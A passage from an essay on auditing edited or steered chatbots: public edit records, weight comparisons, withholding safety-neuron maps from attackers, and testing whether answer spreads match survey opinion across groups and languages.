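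A public record would let outsiders see what the company intended. For each edit, it could list the original model, the purpose, the type and strength of the change, the source of the examples, the people consulted, the test results and the known losses. OpenAI's promise to tell users about legally required omissions covers part of this. Wang and colleagues also propose transparency reports, access controls and usage audits for simulated populations.

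Records depend on the honesty of whoever writes them. If the company publishes its edited weights, anyone can compare them with the originals and see exactly which ones changed, though not necessarily what the changes do. Steering doesn't change the weights, so the company would have to publish the vector and the rule for applying it. The company may have good reason to withhold any map of safety neurons, because attackers could use it. It could give the map to an outside auditor and publish the rest.

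An independent tester could ask the chatbot 100 questions on which Ethiopians are known to disagree and compare the spread of its answers with survey results. If people split 60/40 on a question and the model splits 90/10, their standard deviations are 0.49 and 0.30, so Ziaei's ratio is 0.61. The tester also has to compare the answers themselves, because a model that split 40/60 would have a perfect ratio of 1 even though it had reversed the majority and minority.

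The tester should also check whether simulated people differ only by group label. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) points out that real people differ much more within groups than between them. For political questions, the tester should ask about the same disputed territories in several languages and from several locations, and publish any answers that change.
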